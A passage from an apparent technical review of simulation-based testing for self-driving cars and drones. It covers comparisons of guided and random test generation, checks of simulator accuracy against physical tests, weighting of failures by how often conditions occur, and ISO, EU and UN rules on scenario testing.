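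The engineer should then count distinct failures. If the drone loses the person under the same pines in 38 of the 40 failures, while the random generator's 10 failures have six different causes, the random generator has found more to repair. Listing the causes that only one method found also helps, since two methods with equal totals may reveal different faults.

The result also depends on the baseline, the simpler method that the variants are compared with. Fresh random scenarios are the easiest baseline to beat, because a search near a known failure starts from a dangerous situation. Random changes to the same seed scenario start from that situation too, so comparing against them shows whether choosing changes carefully works better than choosing them at random. Tests written by experts already contain knowledge of what tends to go wrong, so a method that beats them has found something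 the experts left out.

### A lead that came from the collision detector

Haq, Shin and Briand (2023) reported that MORLOT, their tester based on reinforcement learning, found more violations than random testing. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) and traced MORLOT's advantage to the way the code detected collisions.

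MORLOT and a random tester both tested Transfuser in CARLA on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. At each step, each made one of 17 small changes, such as slowing the vehicle in front, moving a pedestrian or thickening the fog. The car had to keep its lane, avoid the vehicle in front, the pedestrian and fixed objects, finish on time and obey traffic rules. MORLOT tried to learn which changes led to violations of these six requirements, while the random tester picked changes at random.

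An initially undocumented setting in the original code controlled how the code detected violations. MORLOT's runs used the simulator's collision and lane sensors. By default, the random tester's runs used calculated distances and counted a collision only when the distance between two objects reached zero. In most of the collisions that the sensors registered, the calculated distance stayed slightly above zero, so the random tester's runs did not count them.

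Giamattei and colleagues ran each method for four hours, 20 times per route. They tried random testing with both kinds of detection. The table gives the average number of violations per run.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, same detection as MORLOT | Random, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

The random tester recorded no collisions with the vehicle in front when collisions were detected from distances only. With the sensors on, it recorded 9.20 per run on the left turn, compared with 9.60 for MORLOT. Once both methods used the same detection, statistical tests found no difference in how many of the six requirements they violated or how quickly. Neither method ever violated more than four.

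MORLOT did no better than chance because it hardly learned anything. It kept a table of how well each change had worked in each situation, but it described a situation by 19 exact numbers, including positions and speeds. The same 19 numbers almost never came up twice, so the table was of little use. MORLOT also spent much of its time trying to make the car hit fixed objects because its reward rose whenever the car came near one, but neither method caused any such collisions.

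### A learner that did beat random testing

Giamattei and colleagues then built a learner without these two problems. It used a deep Q-network, a neural network that can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, and its only goal was to make the car hit the vehicle in front. In another 20 runs per route, each lasting four hours including training, it caused about twice as many of these collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes. It caused significantly fewer than random testing on the left turn.

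The left-turn result came from a poorly designed reward. The learner received a small reward whenever the two vehicles were close and a large one when they collided. It learned to steer the front vehicle back towards the car, which kept them close but seldom caused a collision. The random tester's steering changes mostly cancelled out, so its vehicle went almost straight ahead and often hit an obstacle at the start of the bend. The vehicle then stopped with its rear in the car's lane, and the car ran into it.

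The method that caused more collisions did not find more kinds of collision. On all three routes, the car failed when the vehicle ahead stopped partly in its lane, either after braking there or after hitting something at the roadside. Fixing that one weakness would probably prevent most of the collisions that either method caused. The comparison is fair on time, detection and repetition, but it is weak evidence that the learner finds failures that random testing misses.

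Later work has not settled the question. In *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied requirements that affect one another, such as completing a route and avoiding collisions. They compared two learners by using each to test InterFuser on six roads in CARLA. One combined all its goals into a single reward with equal weights, and the other kept the goals separate and varied their importance during training.

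The two learners were about equally effective in many cases. The learner with separate goals tended to produce more scenarios with violations and covered a wider range of scenarios, while the one with a single reward tended to produce more severe violations. These results can help an engineer choose between the learners, but they don't show whether either would beat random testing.

### Random changes to one base scenario

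In *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), Ebadi, Helali Moghadam and colleagues used a baseline closer to what the canyon engineer needs. They built one scenario by hand, in which a pedestrian crosses the road in front of a car driven by Apollo. Each test was a list of numbers between −1 and 1 that shifted elements of this scenario within set limits. For example, if the limit for time of day is five hours, a value of 1 moves a noon scenario to 17:00.

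An evolutionary search caused twice as many collisions as a generator that made random changes within the same limits. Each method ran 200 simulations of about 10 seconds.

Ebadi and colleagues also report that the failures their search found were more varied, but they measured variety by the distance between scenario settings. Two collisions that differ only in fog and clothing colour count as different under that measure, even if the car failed for the same reason. The simulator gave Apollo the true positions of other road users, so fog and clothing colour probably had little effect on whether it detected the pedestrian.

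### A near-random generator wins a drone contest

Since 2024, researchers have entered drone test generators in contests that give every entrant the same simulation budget and failure detector. Entrants receive a mission for a drone running PX4 and place boxes in the surroundings to make the drone fly dangerously close to a box. They must leave the drone a way through.

Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, describe the first contest. Each generator had 200 simulated flights for each of six missions and could place up to four boxes. The organisers then selected up to 20 of its tests per mission and flew each one five times. A flight earned 5 points if the drone came within 0.25 metres of a box, 2 points if it came within 1 metre and 1 point if it came within 1.5 metres. The score for a test was

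$$\text{score} = \frac{10\,p}{n^2\,t}$$

where $p$ is its average points, $n$ is the number of boxes and $t$ is the flight time in minutes. A four-minute test with two boxes that earned 5 points every time would score 3.1, while the same result with four boxes would score only 0.8. Generators also lost marks if their tests produced nearly identical flight paths.

WOGAN-UAV, which trains a generative neural network as it tests, won with 53.69 points. TUMB, which searches a tree of possible box placements, was close behind with 52.00. The organisers' baseline, Surrealist, came sixth of seven with 9.67. No random generator took part, so the ranking doesn't show whether any of these searches did better than random testing.

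A near-random generator entered in 2025 and won. The new rules cut the number of flights allowed to 100 per mission and the maximum number of boxes to three. Entrants chose which tests to submit for scoring. For each mission, the organisers ranked the generators separately on failures and variety, then added up the ranks, giving failures three times the weight of variety. The table uses results from *Model-Based UAV Test Case Generation* (Shrinah and Bennett, 2025). Close flights are scored tests in which the drone came within 1.5 metres of a box, and the lowest final score wins.

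| Generator | Close flights, three missions | Total failure score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Random | 24 | 17.26 | 6.50 |
| Evolv-1 | 20 | 13.04 | 7.75 |
| TGen-UQ | 2 | 1.95 | 10.75 |
| PALM | 40 | 4.52 | 12.00 |
| Surrealist (baseline) | 15 | 6.21 | 12.00 |
| OptObstacles | 1 | 0.44 | 13.25 |

Evolv-1 uses evolutionary search (Lechthaler, Prandi and colleagues, *Evolv-1 at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*, 2025). TGen-UQ uses Q-learning, the same family of methods as MORLOT (*TGen-UQ at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*, 2025). Both lost to the generator that Shrinah and Eder built around a simple flight simulator.

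That generator uses a layout based on Shrinah and Eder's observation that two boxes can force the drone into an S-shaped path that takes it close to both. The first box stands across the route, with a third of its length on one side and two thirds on the other, and the drone tends to go around the shorter part. The second stands at right angles to the first, near enough to stop the drone from swinging wide. The generator randomly varies the layout's size, angle and position, and uses the simple simulator to discard versions that look harmless. Its win supports random sampling within a layout that experts designed, but doesn't show how well purely random tests would do.

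The contest rules allow this filtering because they limit only full simulations. The simple simulator adds little computing time. Shrinah and Bennett estimate that it can assess 1,000 tests in about 1.5 hours, compared with about 100 hours for the full simulator.

The ranking also depends heavily on the scoring rules. PALM had the most close flights and would have won if the contest had only counted those, but it tied for fourth because its tests were similar to one another and used extra boxes, both of which the rules penalise. TGen-UQ came third with two close flights, helped by the variety of the few tests it submitted.

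In ICST's 2026 *UAV Testing Competition*, failures counted for half of the final score, and the variety of boxes and the variety of flight paths counted for a quarter each. The call for the competition said that the two host events would rank their entrants separately. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* combines the entrants in one recalculated table. Intelligent-UAV-Gen ranks first in that table, which does not include a random generator.

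The same paper also compares its own generator, which uses a neural network to choose among random layouts, with the results of all three years. It ranks first under the 2024 and 2025 rules and second under the 2026 rules. However, the team entered it after the contests ended, and the network's training flights don't count towards its budget of 100 or 200 flights.

Random sampling therefore did well in these results when people had already narrowed down where to sample. The paper argues that a purely random generator would produce far fewer close flights, but it did not test one. The contest missions also started from an empty arena rather than a failed flight, so the results are only indirect evidence about counterfactual variants.

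### Changing one thing in a hand-written test

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides the clearest comparison with hand-written tests. It contains 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario, and the other changes one targeted feature, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The road, starting positions and traffic stay the same. Most counterfactual variants start from a failure, but these start from routes that the stronger driving systems mostly pass.

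Seven learned driving systems and a rule-based expert each drove every route with three random seeds. The table gives the share of routes that each system completed successfully.

| Driver | Original routes | Changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TF++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
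| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The learned systems' success rates fell by 22.8 percent on average. This is a relative figure, which *BLUE* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, writes as

$$100 \times \frac{M_{\text{changed}} - M_{\text{original}}}{M_{\text{original}}}$$

where $M$ is the score on each set of routes. In absolute terms, the average fall was 15 percentage points. For SimLingo it was 24.3 points, so at least 24 in every 100 changed routes produced a failure where the original had produced a pass. The true number could be higher, because some pairs may have gone the other way.

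The expert's results show that nearly all the changed routes could be driven, at least by a program that knows every object's exact position. Gerstenecker and colleagues had also extended the expert to handle their new scenarios, so it isn't fair to expect the learned systems to match its small drop in performance.

Individual pairs show what the original tests missed. PlanT 2.0, which also receives exact positions, scored 100 at a standard roadworks site and 0 when the cones were removed but the large warning sign remained. (These scores combine success rate with CARLA's driving score.) It had apparently learned to change lanes for cones rather than for a blocked lane. In another scenario, an emergency vehicle takes the ego vehicle's right of way. When an ordinary car replaced it, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions, which suggests that they had learned to handle this violation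 only from emergency vehicles.

Scores dropped most when the car had to do something unusual. In one scenario, a wall blocked the whole road. The wall had a photograph of a road on it in four of the five versions and bricks in the fifth. The scores of HiP-AD, SimLingo, TF++ and PlanT 2.0 fell from around 100 on the original routes to 0 on these, although TF++ has lidar, which can detect a wall whatever picture is on it. The same four systems did much better with harmless additions, such as a crowd standing on the pavement.

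Part of the overall drop occurs because developers trained these systems on standard CARLA scenarios, so the original routes were familiar and the changed ones were not. A pass on an original route may reflect memorization more than driving skill, and changing one feature of the route is a good way to check. Fail2Drive shows that controlled changes to hand-written tests reveal new failures. Because people also designed the changed routes, it doesn't show whether an automatic generator would choose better changes than an expert.

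Each pair also has only two settings. It can show that removing the cones matters, but finding out how many cones PlanT 2.0 needs would take a sweep like those of Bulat and colleagues.

### Which baselines the methods beat

The table sorts the main comparisons by baseline. Results from different rows cannot be compared because the software, budgets and definitions of failure differ.

| Baseline | Study | Result for the method, then the baseline |
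|---|---|---|
| Fresh random scenarios | Zhou, rear-end collisions | 23.0% and 4.4% of tests ended in a crash |
| Fresh random scenarios | Elimelech and colleagues, long obstacle track | 110 and 240 tests to find a crash |
| Random changes to the same scenario | Ebadi and colleagues, pedestrian crossing | Twice as many collisions |
| Random changes to the same scenario | Hanselmann and colleagues, other cars' paths | Collisions in 82.5% and 66.7% of scenes |
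| Random changes to the same scenario | Delecki and colleagues, heavy rain | Failures in 51.2% and 25.1% of scenes |
| Random changes to the same scenario | Giamattei and colleagues, MORLOT | No significant difference |
| Random changes to the same scenario | Giamattei and colleagues, deep Q-network | About twice as many collisions on two routes, fewer on the third |
| Random faults in the same missions | Taylor and colleagues, drone sensors | 165 and 5 unsafe conditions |
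| Hand-written tests | Gerstenecker and colleagues, paired routes | Success rate 22.8% lower on changed routes |

Guided search usually finds more failures than random testing, but often no more than twice as many when both start from the same scenario. If guided search finds only more of the same kinds of failures, an engineer could match it by running random changes for twice as long. Avis has a much larger advantage, because random timing often misses the brief moments that matter. Even so, its count of unsafe conditions overstates the number of separate faults, since Taylor and colleagues report only ten new bugs.

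Some of the other results compare specialised tools with each other. Avis beat Bayesian Fault Injection, CounterScene caused more long-range collisions than other traffic generators, and Bug2Scenario kept more failure mechanisms than plain prompting, though its lead on the strict measure could be chance. None of these comparisons shows that the winning tool beats random testing. The drone surrogate has a constrained-random baseline, but the missions differed between the two generators.

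None of these studies makes the most important comparison for counterfactual variants, which would start with a failed test, give variants and fresh random scenarios equal simulation time, and count the distinct faults that each reveals. Bug2Scenario starts with failures but tries to reproduce their mechanisms, while Yaacov and colleagues start with crashes and look for similar tests that the car passes. The drone studies also don't directly compare generated variants with expert-written tests.

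The drone contests could supply much of this evidence if the organisers changed a few rules. They would need to start each mission from a failed flight, enter a purely random generator and a set of expert-written tests, and group the resulting failures by cause before scoring them.

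## From a simulated failure to a claim about the real vehicle

A failure that only a variant reveals is worth repairing if the real vehicle would fail too. Suppose the canyon gust peaks at 13 m/s, the simulated drone comes within 1.3 metres of a branch, and the engineer concludes that the real drone is unsafe in such gusts. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The drone broke the 1.5 metre limit in simulation.
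2. The simulator is accurate for this flight.
3. A gust like this can occur where the drone flies.
4. Such gusts occur often enough to matter.

The first three are enough to show that the real drone would fail in this gust. The engineer needs the fourth to judge how much the failure adds to the drone's overall risk.

The easiest premise to check is that the failure occurred in the simulation. The test may be flaky, or the simulator may have reported a collision that didn't happen, but rerunning the test and checking the log will usually reveal either problem.

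### Why accuracy is hardest to trust in a variant

Engineers check a simulator against real driving or flying, most of which is uneventful. Two wind models that give nearly the same results in a breeze can give very different results in a gale.

Suppose the true force of the wind on the drone is $0.05v^2$ newtons at wind speed $v$. A team measures it at 3 and 5 m/s, gets 0.45 and 1.25 newtons, and programs the simulator with the straight line through those two points:

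$$F = 0.4v - 0.75$$

At 4 m/s, the line gives 0.85 newtons and the true force is 0.80, so the simulator would pass most checks. At 13 m/s, the line gives 4.45 newtons and the true force is 8.45. The simulated drone has to resist only about half the real force, so the real drone will do worse than the test suggests. Cars have a similar problem with tyres, whose grip rises steadily in gentle bends and then levels off. A simulator checked only in ordinary traffic may get the limit of their grip wrong.

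Small errors also matter more near an obstacle. Surrealist's best reconstruction of a real PX4 flight stayed within 75 centimetres of the original path, which is accurate enough in an empty car park. But the canyon drone broke its limit by only 20 centimetres, so an error that size could easily reverse the result.

Searching for failures makes the problem worse, because a search can select for modelling errors just as it can for lucky results. Reruns won't expose a modelling error because it is the same every time, so the drone may fail in all 30 reruns and still be safe in real flight.

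Comparing two runs requires less accuracy than judging one, provided the change between them doesn't affect the simulator's errors. If the simulator overstates clearance by half a metre in both the seed scenario and the variant, the difference between them is still correct. Strengthening the gust may change the error, because the simulator may model gusts badly. Changing when a satellite outage starts is safer because the simulator can represent the start time exactly, although the drift that follows still depends on how it models the backup sensors.

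### One road in three simulators

A team that can't test a real vehicle can at least try a second simulator, because results can differ between simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* gives an example in which the same lane-keeping software drove a 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators. It stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

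The paper's search tool, MultiSim, runs each test in two simulators and favours those that come close to failure in both. The researchers tried it on three lane-keeping systems and treated a failure as valid if it held across the simulators. On average, 47 percent of the failures from single-simulator searches were valid, compared with 70 percent for MultiSim. Running a separate search in each simulator and merging the results gave 65 percent, so most of the improvement came from adding a second simulator rather than from searching with both at once.

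More than half of the failures found in one simulator therefore depended on that simulator. They may still be real, because the simulator that shows a failure may be the better one. In the SimFusion experiments, most disagreements were failures that appeared only in the detailed simulator. Simulators can also share a weakness and produce the same wrong result. Gazebo and AirSim both leave out the effect of terrain on wind, so both could be wrong about the canyon in the same way. An engineer who discards every failure that the simulators disagree on will lose some real ones, so it makes more sense to run physical tests on those cases first.

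### Simulated failures on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, recreated simulated failures on a test track. They made a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, from lidar scans and photographs. In their scenario, a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the hesitation. They picked safe and unsafe cases from the simulations and repeated them with the real car and a pedestrian dummy.

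Of eight track runs based on simulated failures, five (62.5 percent) were unsafe, and in one of those the car hit the dummy. Of the runs based on simulated passes, 93.3 percent were safe. An unsafe run was about nine times as likely after a simulated failure as after a simulated pass, so the simulation results were clearly useful for predicting whether the real car would be safe. The simulated distances were less reliable. In one case that was safe in simulation, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy on the track, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulator.

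With only eight runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 62.5 percent would be about 24 to 91 percent even if the runs were independent, and repeated runs of the same case are not fully independent. The experiment also covered only one manoeuvre at low speed, with the software and simulators of 2020. It is useful as an early demonstration that simulated failures can carry over to a real car, but not as an estimate of how often they do so today.

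Simulated passes deserve as much attention as simulated failures. Suppose an engineer simulates 100 variants, five of them fail, and the proportions from the track hold. About three of those five would fail on the track, but so would about six of the 95 that passed, so the simulation would miss about two thirds of the real failures. The proportions will differ in other scenarios, but when few variants fail in simulation, even a small rate of false passes can mean that the search misses more failures than it finds. An engineer with ten track runs should therefore use some of them to test passes, preferably near misses.

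A track also limits which variants the engineer can check. Fremont and colleagues fixed the starting positions and had the pedestrian walk in a straight line, partly to make the tests practical on the track. The engineer also can't make a 13 m/s gust arrive at a particular second.

### From a drone simulator to the field

For drones, the 2024 framework by Agrawal and colleagues that criticised common wind models also sets out a route from simulation to the field. It assigns each test the level of realism needed to settle it:

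| Level | What the team tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | Individual components, without a simulator |
| 1 | The software in a simulator |
| 2 | Real hardware, such as the flight controller, connected to a simulator |
| 3 | The real drone outdoors, with the people who will operate it |

A test always starts at the lowest level and moves up, because a failure at a desk is much less dangerous than one in the air. At level 3, the framework turns the test description into checklists and instructions for the field crew. Each result stays linked to its requirement, so a team can see which requirements it has checked only in simulation.

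Level 2 helps account for software that may respond more slowly on a drone's own computer than on a powerful desktop machine. It doesn't help with the gust, because the wind is still simulated. Agrawal and colleagues also point out that simulators often leave out fluctuating satellite reception, radio interference and weakening communications. They propose a framework and give a worked example, but they don't report field trials showing how often a level 1 failure recurs at level 3.

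The canyon engineer can check the simulator without flying among trees in a gale. The engineer could fly the drone over an open field on a windy day, record the gusts, and feed the same wind into the simulator. If the real and simulated drones drift by similar amounts in gusts of up to 10 m/s, a prediction for 13 m/s is much more credible than if the simulator had been checked only in calm air. If they differ, the engineer knows roughly how much extra clearance to require in simulation. The field test wouldn't measure how trees disturb the air, so that would need separate measurements.

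### Conditions that nobody has recorded

No flight log contains a 13 m/s gust during a satellite outage under trees, but the logs are short, so this is only weak evidence that the variant is unrealistic. If an event has never happened in 500 missions, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, or one mission in 170, with 95 percent confidence. Extreme wind can crash real drones. Agrawal and colleagues cite Aquila, Meta's drone for providing internet access, which crashed badly when it couldn't cope with a gust.

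European law has a similar rule for cars. Under the EU's approval rules for automated driving, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on EUR-Lex, the values in critical scenarios should cover whatever is reasonably foreseeable, not just those already in databases. The manufacturer still has to support its choices with evidence, such as accident records or data collected during development.

A variant can be unrealistic even when each part of it is realistic. Thick fog and strong gusts both occur in canyons, but seldom together, because wind tends to break up fog. Separate limits on each disturbance, such as the maximum wind speed in a drone's manual, won't rule out unrealistic combinations, so the engineer has to check the combination too.

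### Why failing variants don't add up to a crash rate

The number of failing variants depends on which conditions the search covered, so the engineer has to weight the failures in each condition by how often that condition occurs. In an example with invented values, the engineer runs 200 variants for each of two conditions and counts how often the drone hits a branch.

| | Gust above 12 m/s | Satellite outage under trees |
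|---|---|---|
| Variants in which the drone hits a branch | 120 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Missions with this condition, per 10,000 | 10 | 200 |
| Expected crashes per 10,000 missions | 10 × 0.60 = 6 | 200 × 0.05 = 10 |

Gusts produced twelve times as many failing variants, but outages would cause more crashes.

The estimate for gusts is probably still too high, because it assumes that the variants resemble real gusts above 12 m/s. Suppose the search put 150 of its 200 variants above 14 m/s, where 115 crashed, and only 50 between 12 and 14 m/s, where 5 crashed. If nine out of ten real gusts above 12 m/s stay below 14, the chance of a crash in such a gust is

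$$0.9 \times \frac{5}{50} + 0.1 \times \frac{115}{150} = 0.17$$

instead of 0.60. That makes 1.7 crashes per 10,000 missions, so the outage is about six times as important as the gust. As Zhao and colleagues note, the weighting has to cover the settings within each group of scenarios as well as the groups themselves.

Engineers rarely know these frequencies well. The count of failures is uncertain too. With 10 crashes in 200 variants, the expected number of crashes per 10,000 missions could be from about 5 to 18. Even so, a rough frequency is better than none. Strong gusts would have to be six times as common as the engineer thought for the two failures to be expected equally often, and weather records should be good enough to show whether they are.

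Combinations of conditions need more care, because multiplying their separate frequencies can badly underestimate how often they occur together. Suppose strong gusts occur on 1 percent of missions and outages on 5 percent. If the two were unrelated, both would occur on 1 mission in 2,000. But if both occur only in deep canyons, which account for a tenth of missions, then 10 percent of canyon missions have strong gusts and 50 percent have outages. Even if the two are unrelated within the canyons, they coincide on 1 mission in 200 overall, ten times as often.

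The engineer should also estimate how often the same failure mechanism could operate, because the exact variant, with a 13 m/s gust at 95 seconds, will practically never happen. If the drone hit the branch because its software confused two position estimates, the same fault might also cause collisions in light wind, and the rare variant would have exposed a common problem. Frequency should therefore not be the only basis for choosing what to repair. The International Organization for Standardization's standard 34505 (ISO, 2025) lists criticality and complexity alongside frequency as criteria for evaluating test cases.

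### What ISO asks of a simulator

On 7 October 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506 (ISO, 2026), which sets out criteria and procedures for deciding whether a simulator, or "virtual test environment", is fit for evaluating automated driving in both open and closed loop. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which is more provisional than a full ISO standard. At the draft stage, ISO described it as intended for developers, test organisations and regulators, and as also covering tests that connect real hardware or a whole vehicle to a simulation.

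The announcement followed in November. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the scheme assesses how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it and how people use it. How people use it matters for variants, because a simulator suited to motorway traffic can give poor results for a skid on ice.

The two leaders of the ISO project, Anctil and Khastgir, had worked on this problem before. In *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*, they and their colleagues checked an earlier approach against physical tests at a Canadian government track.

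The ISO document doesn't cover the validation of individual models, such as models of a sensor or a vehicle's motion. An engineer who makes the road icier or the camera noisier would therefore need separate evidence that the model behind that change is accurate. It also doesn't cover assessment of the driving software. Highways News reports that the document's principles could extend to aviation, but for now it is about road vehicles.

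### Scenario tests in approval rules

The EU rules allow simulation as evidence, especially for scenarios that are hard to create on a track or a public road. The manufacturer has to show that the simulator is valid for the scenario and how its results compare with physical tests. The assessment must define the range of conditions in which the simulator may be used, and the manufacturer has to add a safety margin where the results are uncertain. If a similar rule applied to the canyon drone, and simulated clearances could be wrong by 0.75 metres, the drone would need 2.25 metres of clearance in simulation to meet a 1.5 metre limit.

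Two other requirements suit counterfactual testing. Simulations with random elements must be exactly repeatable, and manufacturers have to vary the model's inputs to find which affect the results most.

Simulation alone isn't enough for approval. The authority must also run or witness a minimum set of physical tests. It picks the combinations of speed, road curvature and target position after the manufacturer declares the system's limits, so preparing only for a fixed list of tests would be risky. The cut-in tests must vary the distance, relative speed and time to collision, and include some cut-ins where the car can't avoid a collision.

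In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added tests for cars that park themselves. In one test, the tester takes the smallest object that the system must detect, puts it in up to eight places, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp, and checks that the car stops each time. These placements are close to a set of counterfactual variants, though moving the object from a flat road to a ramp also changes the slope.

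The United Nations adopted its own rules in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and road trials, and show that their test environments are credible. Their systems must drive at least as well as a competent human. According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the rules rely less on fixed pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented case that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring after release.

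That leaves open how far an assessor can go in questioning the manufacturer's tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April 2026 proposal from the engineering association SAE. Assessors could ask for variations of scenarios that the manufacturer had already tested, with different starting conditions, ranges or weather. These could lie at or beyond the edge of the conditions the system is designed for, and they should be comparable with the original results or with the system's expected behaviour. If adopted, the proposal would bring something very like counterfactual variants into the approval process.

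Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU process never resolves the uncertainty about how these vehicles will behave, but continues the testing on public roads with the public as subjects. The description is fair, since the rules do depend on monitoring after approval. But it would be hard to do otherwise, because by Kalra and Paddock's figures a developer would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles before release, which none can do. The monitoring can also improve the simulator. EU manufacturers must report every year whether their vehicles perform as safely on the road as the assessment before release indicated, and developers can check whether the simulator would have predicted each real near miss.

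In 2024, Agrawal and colleagues found that no standard or regulation required thorough validation of small drones, and that teams often tested them ad hoc. The canyon engineer would have had to decide alone how much evidence was enough.
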